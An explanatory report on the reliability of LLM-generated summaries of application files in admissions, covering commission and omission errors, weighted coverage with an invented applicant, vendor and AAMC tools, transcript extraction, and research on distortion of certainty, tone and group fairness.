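# Reliability of LLM-Generated Summaries in Admissions Decisions

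## What is an LLM summary of an application, and when is it wrong?

An LLM summary of an application is a short text that a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) generates from an applicant's documents for the person deciding on the application. Some universities, medical schools and residency programmes (specialist training for doctors) have begun to use such summaries. A summary can be wrong because it contains a statement that the documents don't support, or because it leaves out something that should have counted. Most tests of summaries check for false statements, but an applicant can also lose a place because of an omission.

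### The file and its readers

The file is everything the office holds on one applicant, and the officer is whoever reads it and decides or recommends. The file's contents depend on the institution. *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (Lee, Thymes and colleagues, 2023) studies a selective US university where applicants send test scores, honours, descriptions of their activities and a personal essay through the Common Application, an online form that many colleges share. The university also asks for two more essays and two recommendation letters, which come as PDFs. For 14.4% of the applications, either the essays or the letters were missing or the researchers' software could not extract the text. The University of California asks for short answers to four of eight prompts, and its Berkeley campus invites only a minority of applicants to submit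 recommendation letters.

According to the University of California's *Annual Report on Undergraduate Admissions Requirements and Comprehensive Review* (2026), the Irvine campus reviewed 123,458 first-year applications for autumn 2025 with 163 outside readers and about 50 of its own staff. That is roughly 580 files per reader over a three-month season, not counting the 29,068 files that a senior reader reviewed again. Berkeley and UCLA have at least two people read every first-year file.

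These readers practise holistic review, which Bastedo (2025) defines in *Holistic Admissions* as evaluating academic credentials in the context of the opportunities an applicant had in family, school and neighbourhood. He calls this definition an ideal type and notes that some admissions professionals mean only that they consider every part of the application, while others mean that they ask what the whole person would contribute. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, finds that nearly all selective US colleges use some form of holistic review but weigh the parts differently. Nearly all medical schools also report using elements of it, according to *Holistic Review in Medical School Admissions* by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

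Summarizing an application for holistic review is hard because the facts that supply context rarely appear in a labelled field. A grade average has a known place on a transcript, but the reason for a bad year may be one sentence in an essay or a remark in a letter. Berkeley requires its readers to list the qualitative factors they found, such as persistence in the face of challenges, alongside their recommendation. A reader who worked from a summary alone could not list any factor the summary left out.

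### Summarising, extracting, scoring and deciding

People discussing "AI in admissions" often conflate four uses of software. Summarising produces a shorter text about the applicant. Extraction pulls named items, such as a chemistry grade or a graduation date, into fixed fields. Scoring gives the applicant a number or a rank, and deciding determines who gets in.

An extracted grade is either right or wrong, and anyone with the transcript can check it in seconds. A score can't be checked against a sentence in the file, so an office can only test whether it agrees with trained readers or predicts something of value. Two systems score applicants without giving the officer a written account to read. The University of California, Davis computes a predicted score from the quantitative data in each application and sends the file to another reader when the officer's score differs from it. Lee and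 colleagues trained a model on past decisions to predict who would gain admission, then used its predictions to sort applicants into ten bands.

Some products mix these uses. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that both extracts and summarises information from asylum interviews. Officials can use it as an aid but cannot decide a claim with it alone. Liaison, an admissions software vendor, states in *Working with AI Application Summaries* that its summaries do not score, rank, recommend or apply judgment. That may be true of the wording, but it is harder to accept for the content, because any program that turns a long file into a few paragraphs has to choose which facts to keep, and that choice amounts to a ranking of what matters.

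*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that the asylum tool creates new text instead of indexing the original, and that crucial information may be lost as a result. Johari (2026) similarly distinguishes a retrieval tool, which brings up existing passages, from a generative model, which reconstructs testimony as new prose. Both sources criticize the asylum tool, but the distinction doesn't depend on their legal conclusions, because a summary replaces the applicant's own words, which a search result would show.

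### How the text comes about

An LLM generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and the program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. To get a summary, the software gives the model an instruction (the prompt) and the text of the file, then runs the loop. An older method, shown in Stanford's lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models*, was to put "tl;dr" after an article, because a short version of the article is a likely continuation. Current models are further trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, so a plain request works. The software can also put a standing instruction, the system prompt, before the request without showing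 it to the user. If the program picks each token at random according to the probabilities, two runs on the same file can produce different summaries. The basic loop doesn't check finished sentences against the transcript or letter they describe, so an office that wants this check has to add it as a separate step.

### Measuring the two kinds of error

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the file supports:

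$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

A commission error is a statement in the summary that the applicant's file contradicts or does not support. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for grading summaries, distinguishes errors that distort something in the source from errors that add something a reader could not infer from it. Changing an applicant's role in a club is a distortion, and an award that appears nowhere in the file is an addition. Because the summary is judged only against the file, it is faithful even when it repeats a lie from the applicant's essay. Adding a true fact about the applicant's school is a commission error if no document in the file mentions it.

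An omission is a fact in the file that matters to the decision and is missing from the summary. Most of a file has to go missing, or there would be no point in summarising it, so nobody can count omissions without first saying which facts are relevant. Coverage is the share of those relevant facts that the summary includes. Song and colleagues call this completeness and count every fact equally. For admissions it makes sense to give each fact a weight according to its importance:

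$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\text{weight of relevant facts included}}{\text{weight of all relevant facts}}$$

A summary's faithfulness and completeness can differ widely. Song and colleagues illustrate their method with a three-sentence summary that is 33% faithful, because only one sentence is free of error, and 75% complete, because it includes three of the four key facts. The opposite case, high faithfulness with low completeness, is the dangerous one in admissions because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no passage in the output to check.

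Both numbers are less exact than they look. Faithfulness depends on the unit of counting. Song and colleagues count sentences, so one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. Coverage depends on who writes the list of facts. Song and colleagues think humans are best placed to write it, because they know the priorities of their field. Human annotators still disagree when they check summaries. In the two sets of news summaries that Song and colleagues used for testing, agreement between annotators was 0.58 on errors in sentences and 0.66 on whether a listed fact was present, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Admissions officers would also have to agree on the list, and they don't all mean the same thing by holistic review.

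### An invented applicant

Suppose an applicant, Carla Dunn, has ten relevant facts in her file. Eight have weight 1 and two have weight 3. A model writes a seven-statement summary.

| Fact in the file | Source | Weight | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average of 3.7 | Transcript | 1 | Yes |
| Six advanced courses | Transcript | 1 | Yes |
| Grades fell in tenth grade | Transcript | 1 | Yes |
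| Second place in a regional maths contest | Honours list | 1 | Yes |
| Saturday job in a pharmacy | Activities list | 1 | Yes |
| Wants to study chemistry | Essay | 1 | Yes |
| Co-founded a bicycle repair club | Activities list | 1 | Wrongly, as "founded" |
| Speaks Portuguese at home | Essay | 1 | No |
| Cared for a sick parent during tenth grade | Teacher's letter | 3 | No |
| Grades recovered afterwards | Transcript | 3 | No |

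The heavier weights are invented, but the choice of facts has a basis in real admissions policy. The University of California's *Comprehensive review* lists among its selection factors both recent, marked improvement in academic performance and accomplishments in light of a student's life experiences and special circumstances. It gives no fixed weights for its factors, and the weights can vary by campus and year.

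Six of the summary's seven statements are correct, so faithfulness is 6/7, or 0.86. A garbled fact does not count as included, so plain coverage is 6/10, or 0.60. The included facts have a combined weight of 6 out of 14, so weighted coverage is 6/14, or 0.43.

Suppose a careful officer compares each statement in the summary with the file. She changes "founded" to "co-founded", which raises faithfulness to 7/7 but weighted coverage only to 7/14, or 0.50. The summary still omits the illness and the recovery, so the next reader sees a student whose grades fell for no stated reason. If she had instead added those two facts but missed the false "founded", faithfulness would be 8/9, or 0.89, and weighted coverage 12/14, or 0.86. This second repair would help Carla far more, even though it gives a lower faithfulness score.

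The original summary's weighted coverage depends on the weight *w* given to each of the two heavy facts. It equals 6/(8 + 2*w*), which is 0.60 when *w* is 1, 0.43 when it is 3, and 0.33 when it is 5. Readers can therefore learn little from a coverage figure if the office doesn't publish the weights with it.

Even with well-chosen weights, the formula counts each fact as if it stood alone. Neither it nor the faithfulness score measures the harm a true statement can do when the summary omits the facts that qualify it. Removing the statement about falling grades from the original summary lowers faithfulness to 5/6, or 0.83, and weighted coverage to 5/14, or 0.36. Yet the shorter summary would probably mislead an officer less, because the original hurts Carla by reporting the fall in her grades without the explanation or the recovery.

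### Why asylum casework belongs here

There is little published evidence on summaries in admissions, and the best-documented official trial of LLM summaries in deciding applications comes from the Home Office, the British ministry that rules on asylum claims. As in admissions, an official has a long record about one person, little time, and a decision to write. But the tool summarizes an interview transcript, which according to the Home Office can run to 50 pages or more. The transcript records one person's spoken answers to questions, whereas Carla's file is a mixture of tables, lists and prose by several authors. The official who decides may not have conducted the interview.

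The stakes are also much higher in asylum decisions than in admissions. A wrongly refused asylum claimant may face return to persecution or torture, while a student rejected by one selective university can usually study elsewhere; Klasik points out that most US colleges accept most of their applicants. Refused claimants can ordinarily appeal to a tribunal, according to the legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, and the law is stricter about what the official must consider. The opinion cites a Court of Appeal judgment that requires decision-makers to consider everything material and give each item the weight it deserves, "great or little". A selective university has more freedom to decide what counts. It also compares applicants for a limited number of places, so a fact missing from one summary lowers that applicant against all the others, whereas each asylum claim is judged separately against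 a legal test.

An error rate from the asylum trial is therefore decent evidence about how well an LLM condenses a long interview, but weaker evidence about how well it summarizes transcripts and reference letters. Omissions could also change the outcome much more or less often in admissions than in asylum cases.

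## Who uses these summaries in admissions, and for what?

At least one vendor sells LLM summaries to admissions offices, and the AAMC has published designs for them. The universities in press reports mostly describe other uses of AI, such as standardising transcripts and reviewing essays. Nobody seems to know how many admissions officers rely on summaries, but the purposes of the summaries are better documented.

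### The pressure on admissions offices

According to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, the Common App handled 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–2026 season, 5% more than the year before. A single 5% increase is unlikely to make an office change how it reads applications, so the existing workload probably matters more. Irvine's readers already had about 580 files each. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026), admissions departments want to streamline staff work while higher education faces funding pressures, and thousands of students will get faster decisions as a result.

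In a letter to congressional investigators, the committee raises the possibility that applicants' use of AI may add to the load, because a student who can draft essays quickly can apply to more places. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines a US master's programme in public policy that forbids AI-written essays. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of its applicants sent at least one essay that a commercial detector classed as mainly AI-written. An LLM summary of such a file would often condense text that another LLM wrote.

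### Liaison's summary feature

Liaison says that officers can click an icon in an application to get an AI Application Summary, a short narrative about the forms, references and documents that their office has chosen to include. It promises that the narrative adds no data from outside the application and does not infer the applicant's intent. It suggests that officers use the summary before they open the sections of a file, to make triage and the initial review easier. An administrator can set the length to short, medium or long, and Liaison calls the shorter summaries ideal for quick triage.

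An omission could hurt an applicant most during triage. An officer who puts a file at the bottom of the pile because of a short summary may never open the letter that would have changed her mind. Shorter summaries also have to leave out more context, and Liaison recommends the shortest version for this stage, when the officer has read the least of the file.

The settings can cause omissions before the model runs. If an office excluded references from the summary, the model would not receive the teacher's letter that explains Carla Dunn's bad year. The administrator also chooses one user role, and the software leaves any field hidden from that role, such as country of citizenship in Liaison's example, out of every summary. An office might well want this, but the restriction works on fields, so it may not remove a mention of citizenship in an applicant's essay.

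Everyone with permission to view the summary sees the same text, and users can generate a new one only after the application or the settings have changed. Two officers reading the same file therefore start from the same mistakes. If Berkeley or UCLA adopted such a tool, the second reading of each first-year file would be less independent of the first. The software keeps the old versions, which gives the office a useful record of what its officers saw.

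All of this is the vendor's own account. Liaison's instructions for the feature include no error rate and no mention of source links, which connect a statement in the summary to the passage that supports it.

### The AAMC's model summaries

The AAMC's *Guide to Navigating AI Use Cases in Medical Education Selection* (2025) describes four designs that the association developed with medical education experts for medical schools and residency programmes that receive thousands of applications. Source links are central to these designs, two of which produce summaries.

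The AAMC's *Use Case 4* pairs "smart summaries" with a score. A statistical model learns from past candidates and gives each new one an "Interview Likelihood Score" from 0 to 100. An LLM then summarises the personal statement, activity descriptions and letters around priorities the programme has defined, such as community service or research. Each item in the summary comes with its location in the file and a line of reasoning.

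The AAMC illustrates this with an invented applicant, Alex Rivera, who scores 85. Rivera's summary lists more than 20 hours of paid work a week during college, citing the CV and personal statement, and includes the reasoning that the work "indicates financial need and time management skills". An officer can check the hours, but the financial need is a guess, since students also take jobs for other reasons. Unless something else in the file supports it, the claim of financial need is a commission error, even though the source link beside it is correct.

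The summary is also unbalanced. Everything in its narrative part favours Rivera, while the one awkward fact, two attempts at Step 1 of the US medical licensing examination, appears only among the statistics. An officer would learn about the second attempt but not the reason for it, much as Carla's officer learned that her grades fell but not why.

A summary built on the AAMC's *Use Case 3* would be more likely to include such a reason. The AAMC presents it as a way to continue holistic review after Supreme Court rulings restricted the use of demographic factors. The LLM searches essays and activity descriptions for circumstances such as family obligations, interrupted schooling or distance from health care. The software combines these with indicators such as Pell Grant status (federal aid for students with low incomes) and data on the applicant's school and neighbourhood. The officer sees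 a dashboard with evidence linked to each item. In the example, another invented applicant transferred from a community college, grew up 60 miles from the nearest hospital and attended a high school where 67% of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

This design is meant to find the kind of fact that was missing from Carla's summary, but it also uses data the applicant may never have submitted. Liaison promises not to use outside data. An office that followed the AAMC would have to count the school and neighbourhood data as part of the file when it measured a summary's faithfulness.

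The AAMC warns that LLMs may generate plausible but incorrect details and that teams often place too much faith in early demonstrations. A mid-season model update can also change the outputs, so that applicants in the same cohort are treated differently. The AAMC recommends keeping to one model version and having people systematically evaluate the outputs against detailed rubrics. These recommendations are sensible, but the guide is a set of proposals with invented outputs, and it reports no accuracy figures from a programme that has tried them.

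### Extraction from transcripts, letters and essays

Universities seem more willing to talk about extraction. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from the LLM Claude, describes a University of Pennsylvania statement that staff use AI to check that applications are complete and to standardise transcripts, and that people review every output that involves an applicant's file. Several companies sell tools for this kind of work. *3 Questions for EdVisorly’s Manny Smith* (Kim, 2026) is an interview with the head of one that helps colleges evaluate transcripts and award transfer credit. Residency programmes can use Cortex, from the company Thalamus.

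Researchers have described the process more fully than vendors have. Isley and colleagues took 7,462 applications to the public policy programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025, and used LLMs to turn the documents into 216 measures. They designed the measures with the programme's admissions officers.

| Documents | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 155 | Grade averages by subject, trends over time, honours |
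| Recommendation letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement, how well the writer knows the applicant |
| Essays | 14 | Grammar, clarity, evidence of leadership potential |
| Résumés | 8 | Years of work in the public sector |

The transcripts needed four steps:

1. A small model, gpt-5-nano, detected rotated pages. The researchers' software turned them upright, raised the contrast and removed watermarks.
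2. Microsoft's Document Intelligence converted the page images into text.
3. A larger model, gpt-5-mini, pulled out each course with its credits and grade in a loose format, which removed clutter that might cause errors later.
4. The same model put the results into fixed fields and converted grade averages to the American 4.0 scale.

About half the applicants had studied outside the United States, so the conversion mattered a lot. The model used the key on the transcript if there was one. Otherwise, it used keys for the country where the applicant had studied from Scholaro, a database that the admissions office also uses. A converted average is harder to check than a copied grade because the officer has to find the right key and redo the calculation.

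Five officers gave 460 ratings of the quality of 100 essays, and the researchers used these ratings to weight the LLM's seven essay scores. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, so it accounted for about half of the variation in them (0.70² = 0.49). Because the weights came from the same officers' ratings, agreement on new essays would probably be somewhat lower. The comparison also tests how well the LLM judges quality, not how accurately it copies facts. Transcripts supplied 155 of the 216 measures, but the researchers don't give the share of grades that came out wrong when they describe the transcript steps.

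The researchers ran a stricter check on a simpler task. Before testing the essays for AI writing, they had gpt-5-nano reproduce each one without headers or essay prompts. A program compared each copy with the original character by character, and the model then flagged differences that might have changed the text. The researchers reviewed about 1,200 flagged cases by hand and reversed the model's changes in a small number of essays. An admissions office can't check summaries this way because a summary, unlike a copy, is supposed to differ from its source.

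Missing values raise a separate problem. When a yes-or-no measure was missing, Isley and colleagues filled in "false" and added a marker where the gap itself might be informative. This is a normal way to prepare data for a statistical model. But if an admissions officer saw data filled in this way, an applicant whose honours the software had missed would be wrongly shown as having none.

In a companion paper, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), the same three researchers, Isley, Gaebler and Goel, used 396 measures for 1,112 applications from the 2025–2026 cycle. To choose the measures, they began with the officers' scoring guide and watched the officers at work. When a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgment, the researchers looked for relevant information that their measures had missed. An admissions office could use the same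 method to find omissions, but it would need officers who had read the full files, not just the extracted fields.

Both studies used the measures for statistical analysis, and neither tested officers who decided from extracted fields instead of the documents. The work is good evidence that extraction at this scale is feasible, but it doesn't establish that an officer could safely rely on the results.

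### Scoring, screening and decisions

News reports often say that a college uses AI to "read" essays, which could mean that the software summarises the essay for an officer, scores it or looks for signs that the applicant didn't write it. Bloomberg Government names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) among the schools whose admissions departments are turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) says some colleges are not eager to discuss the subject.

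According to the Los Angeles Times, Caltech used VIVA, a tool from the company Initial View, to help screen roughly 10% of recent early applicants. This does not fit neatly into any of the four uses. Ashley Pallie, Caltech's dean of undergraduate admissions, describes VIVA as a way to bring more authenticity into applications and says the university plans to expand its use of AI in 2026.

There are clearer examples of LLMs being used for scoring, including the system at the University of California, Davis. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how an LLM scored about 1,200 statements for a research programme at Purdue University and cited excerpts as evidence. *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* (Carapezza, 2026), an investigation for the Boston broadcaster GBH, covers colleges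 that use AI to sort and evaluate applicants. It raises concerns about privacy, transparency and equity, while some colleges defend the technology as a way to streamline tasks.

Vendors usually promote these tools for their speed. INTO University Partnerships, which recruits international students, claims that its AI process shortens handling times that used to be weeks long. That claim is about time, and a faster process could have a higher or lower error rate than the one it replaced. In Times Higher Education's *‘No humans, no hassle’ but does AI for overseas admissions work?*, experts see a "move fast and break things" mindset in the wider use of AI in international recruitment.

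Colleges told the Los Angeles Times that they do not rely on AI to make admissions decisions. The House Committee on Education and Workforce mentions other reports that some schools use AI for final decisions or are considering it, but names none of them.

### How common is any of this?

The available surveys don't measure the use of AI summaries. Volt, a higher-education publication, cites a survey by the company Intelligent in which 71% of institutions that use AI in admissions use it to review transcripts. The figure is undated and probably old, and it covers only institutions that use AI, so it doesn't show the share of all colleges. Shimabukuro reports that Kaplan, a test-preparation company, surveyed 220 admissions officers in mid-2025 and found that 68% had no policy on generative AI in essays. That question was about what applicants may do, so it doesn't show how many offices use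 AI themselves.

*Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) covers a report by the student advocacy group Student Defense, which concludes that rules lag behind the use of AI in higher education generally, including admissions.

On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, how colleges use AI to select students and award scholarships, and how widespread these uses are. It also asked how colleges ensure that the outputs are accurate and impartial. There is little public information about these safeguards. Penn's commitment to human review is one of the more specific public statements, but it leaves unclear whether the reviewer compares the output with the original transcript or only checks that it looks plausible.

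## How does a summary come to distort an applicant's file?

Before a model can summarize an applicant's file, software has to read the pages and join the documents into one text. An office can check the result of both steps for errors. The model then selects, shortens and rewords facts all while generating the summary token by token. If a fact is missing from the summary, it's often impossible to tell at which of these steps it was lost.

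### Reading the pages

Many transcripts arrive as scans, which optical character recognition (OCR) converts to text. OCR can misread a smudged B as an 8 or put a grade in the row of the course above. Cortex, the tool for residency programmes, uses OCR and language processing to extract grades for clerkships (a medical student's hospital rotations) from transcripts, according to its maker, Thalamus. An LLM also helps to standardise course names across schools. The tool ranks each applicant's grades by percentile, so a misread grade can also produce a wrong rank. Thalamus has acknowledged that some extracted grades were wrong and says it corrected them promptly. In the reported cases, faculty found the right grade by checking the original documents.

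A summary can also distort a file by leaving out its charts. Medical schools describe their students to residency programmes in a letter called the Medical Student Performance Evaluation (MSPE). *Who to Interview?*, a study of these letters, explains that grading policies vary between schools, so the appendices should use charts to compare a student's performance with that of classmates. Software that extracts only text could keep the word "Honors" and lose the chart showing that half the class received it.

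Later checks can also miss reading errors. If OCR turned Carla Dunn's 3.7 into 3.1, a summary reporting 3.1 would match the text the model received, so only someone who opened the scan would see the mistake.

### Joining the documents

The software can join the documents into one long input, and a fact's position there can affect whether it reaches the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes the best-known pattern, "lost in the middle". In tests, models answering questions from several documents were most accurate when the relevant fact was near the beginning or the end. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that summaries, too, often leave out material from the middle of the source.

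Suppose the letter about Carla's sick parent comes last in her file. If the office then adds a long school profile after it, the letter will be closer to the middle of the file, and the summary may leave out the illness even though the letter hasn't changed.

The effect of a passage's position on a summary depends on the model. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, that this pattern shifts with the length of the input, and that the effect was marginal in one test of practical retrieval systems. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries overemphasised early text in 10.12% of cases. The texts being summarised were single reviews and interviews, which are simpler than an applicant's file with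 several authors.

Joining documents can also make it unclear who wrote what. If the software strips the headings between them, Carla's own claim about her bicycle club may appear in the summary as her teacher's statement.

### Choosing what matters

A 250-word summary of a 5,000-word file is 5% of the file's length. Suppose the teacher explains in one 20-word sentence that Carla had a bad year because of illness. If the summary gave every passage space in proportion to its length, that sentence would get one word. Reporting the illness in ten words takes ten times that share, which leaves less room for the rest of the file.

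Whether the summary includes the teacher's sentence depends on the prompt and on patterns the model learned in training. If the prompt only asks for a summary of the application, it gives the model none of the institution's criteria, so the result will probably resemble a typical student profile, with grades, prizes and career plans. Asking for circumstances that affected the applicant's grades makes the summary much more likely to include the teacher's sentence. But the office can only ask for what it thought of in advance, and a prompt about research and leadership could lead the model to omit Carla's Saturday job.

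*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on personal essays. The study used three small open models to summarise 154 life-story interviews with Americans, each about 3,500 words long. The prompt asked how the person finds meaning in life and what their core values are. Resilience, family and personal growth were the most common values in the output.

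Three psychology students who had read eight of the interviews in full said that the summaries omitted or glossed over important events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another interviewee described early academic success and then an addiction connected with his family, but according to one summary, his entire life had revolved around addiction. Carla's summary had the same fault.

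These examples don't show how often the summaries omitted something. The students at first thought the summaries covered the whole interviews rather than one section, so the researchers discarded their omission ratings and removed the comments that didn't apply. The pattern was still common in the remaining comments. The prompt may also have contributed, because a question about meaning and values invites an uplifting answer.

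Leaving something out also harms some applicants much more than others. *Does the Medical Student Performance Evaluation Change the Decision*, a study of 877 residency applications, found that for 94.5% of them, reading the MSPE made no meaningful difference to the likelihood of an interview invitation. For the other 48 or so, reviewers cited the narrative comments from clinical rotations as the main reason for the difference. A summary without those comments would do little harm in most cases, so an office that tested it on a few dozen files might well conclude that it was safe.

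Length also changes what a summary includes. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this as a test, asking models for shorter and shorter summaries of the same text and tracking which questions can still be answered from each one. Summaries of Carla's file might give her grade average at every length but explain why her grades fell only at 500 words.

A longer summary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested models that summarise several videos at once. When the requested length increased, videos in the middle gained less coverage than those at the edges in four of six datasets. Application files are very different from videos, but an office that switches to longer summaries should check whether the extra words cover the letters or just add detail about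 the first essay.

### Dropping the qualifications

A summary can include a fact but leave out the words that limited it. Suppose a teacher writes that Carla led two of her group's four lab presentations last spring, and the summary calls her a confident leader. This is hard to call false, but it presents two events as a general trait.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions that had become broader than the original's. They counted a conclusion as broad if it turned a result about particular participants into a general truth, moved it from the past to the present tense, or recommended an action. One original text reported that two doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without affecting their body mass index. The summary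 by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries contained one under each of three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
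| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model here except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Those odds were nearly five times as high for the LLMs as for experts who summarised medical articles for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*.

The newest models in this study date from early 2025, and they were summarizing research papers, not reference letters. But letters are full of specific events from which a reader might infer a trait, so the same distortion probably happens to them sometimes. An admissions office should not assume that adding "be accurate" to the prompt will help.

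Shortening can also replace a specific fact with a vague one. *Not too long do read* (2025) finds that, in very short summaries of scientific papers, those written by most models mentioned fewer people, places, organisations and other specifics for their length than those written by humans. Carla's second place in a regional maths contest might become "success in competitions", which could also describe a national title.

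### Changing the certainty and the tone

If the teacher wrote that the illness "may have affected" Carla's grades, a summary that reports the illness as the cause presents a guess as fact, which helps her. The same kind of change could hurt an applicant whose letter suggests they may have struggled with deadlines.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models change a statement's certainty when they rewrite it. They used GPT-5.4 mini to compare each rewrite with its original. People agree poorly on such comparisons (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical person did.

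Recent large models still changed how certain claims sounded. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 46.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5%. When they paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, the figures were 27.4%, 19.0% and 18.6%. Most of the models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

The researchers also tested five smaller models on whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts, but only 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Nobody has yet properly validated the document-level measure against human judgments. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may stay closer to the source when it describes a particular patient, about whom they have no prior information. Applicants are also particular people, so the radiology figures are probably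 the better guide to admissions.

Repeated rewriting makes the distortion worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of radiology sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. A reference letter could go through a similar chain if a teacher polished it with an LLM and the admissions office then summarised it with another.

Instructions to preserve the original certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases, but the certainty of about 40% of the rewritten scientific findings still changed. Results conflict on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of overgeneralisation at temperature 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more changes of certainty at 0 than at their usual setting. An admissions office that lowered the temperature to reduce overgeneralisation might therefore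 get more changes of certainty.

A summary can change the tone of its source even when every fact is right. Alessa and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, used an LLM to classify each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two classifications differed in 26.42% of cases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* rounds this to 26.5% and describes it as a share of product reviews. That is probably too narrow, because the corresponding average in the first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered 1,000 reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews.

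The first version tested four models, and the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by Phi-3-mini. In admissions, this kind of change could turn a teacher's strong praise into polite approval. The lead author, Abeer Alessa, told Live Science that student profiles in school admissions are one of the high-stakes cases where a change of framing could affect how a reader sees a person.

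The final study used GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models: Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. All are weak by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current models. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) offers some support from a broader test of 27 models, whose summaries of news often framed events more than human-written summaries did. But it measured whether a summary contained framing, not whether its tone had moved away from the source. The 26.5% figure is good evidence that the problem exists, but a poor estimate of how often it would happen to an application today.

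### Do the errors fall unevenly on groups?

The best-controlled test is in Rickman (2025), *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, which used 617 care records of older people in London. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record, identical except for gender, so any consistent difference between the two sets of summaries had to come from the summarising model.

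Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems in summaries about men. In one pair of summaries based on the same record, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the originals and found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million possible cases. Invention was therefore too rare to explain the difference, which came from omissions in the women's summaries.

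The records were under 500 words and the models date from 2024, so the percentages won't carry over to an admissions office. An office could still use the same method by swapping the names and pronouns in old applications and comparing the summaries.

Subbiah and colleagues looked at race as well as gender. In one summary, a Black interviewee's account of growing up with few positive interactions with white people became "hatred for white people". Interviewees tell different stories, so comparing their summaries can't fully separate the model's bias from the content. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the interviewee's race and gender. For Black men, this made all three models less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among the person's values, which are qualities applicants often write essays to show. The researchers caution that many of the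 shifts were small.

*Bias in News Summarization* (2023), by contrast, found very little gender or racial bias in which content the models selected, and where gender bias did appear, it often came with invented material. Rickman found nearly the reverse in Gemma. The results seem to depend so much on the model and the text that finding little bias in one product is weak evidence that another is unbiased.

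Where material appears in a file can also lead summaries to treat groups of applicants differently. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* cites a study in which Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect before summarising them and found that the summaries could favour whichever group came first. Summaries might similarly favour or disadvantage applicants whose schools send longer or differently ordered paperwork.

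Evidence on translated documents and unusual school systems is harder to find, but both could lead to errors. In France 14 out of 20 is a good mark, but a summary that turned it into 70% would make it look mediocre to an American admissions officer. A translated letter has already been reworded once before the model summarizes it.

Some of the unfairness is already in the file. *Differences in words used to describe racial and gender groups*, a study of Medical Student Performance Evaluations, found that white applicants were more likely than Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants to be described with words such as "outstanding" and "exceptional". "Competent" was the only ability word that letter writers used more for Black applicants than for any other group. A faithful summary would repeat this difference, and a summary that kept only the most striking adjective from each letter might exaggerate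 it.

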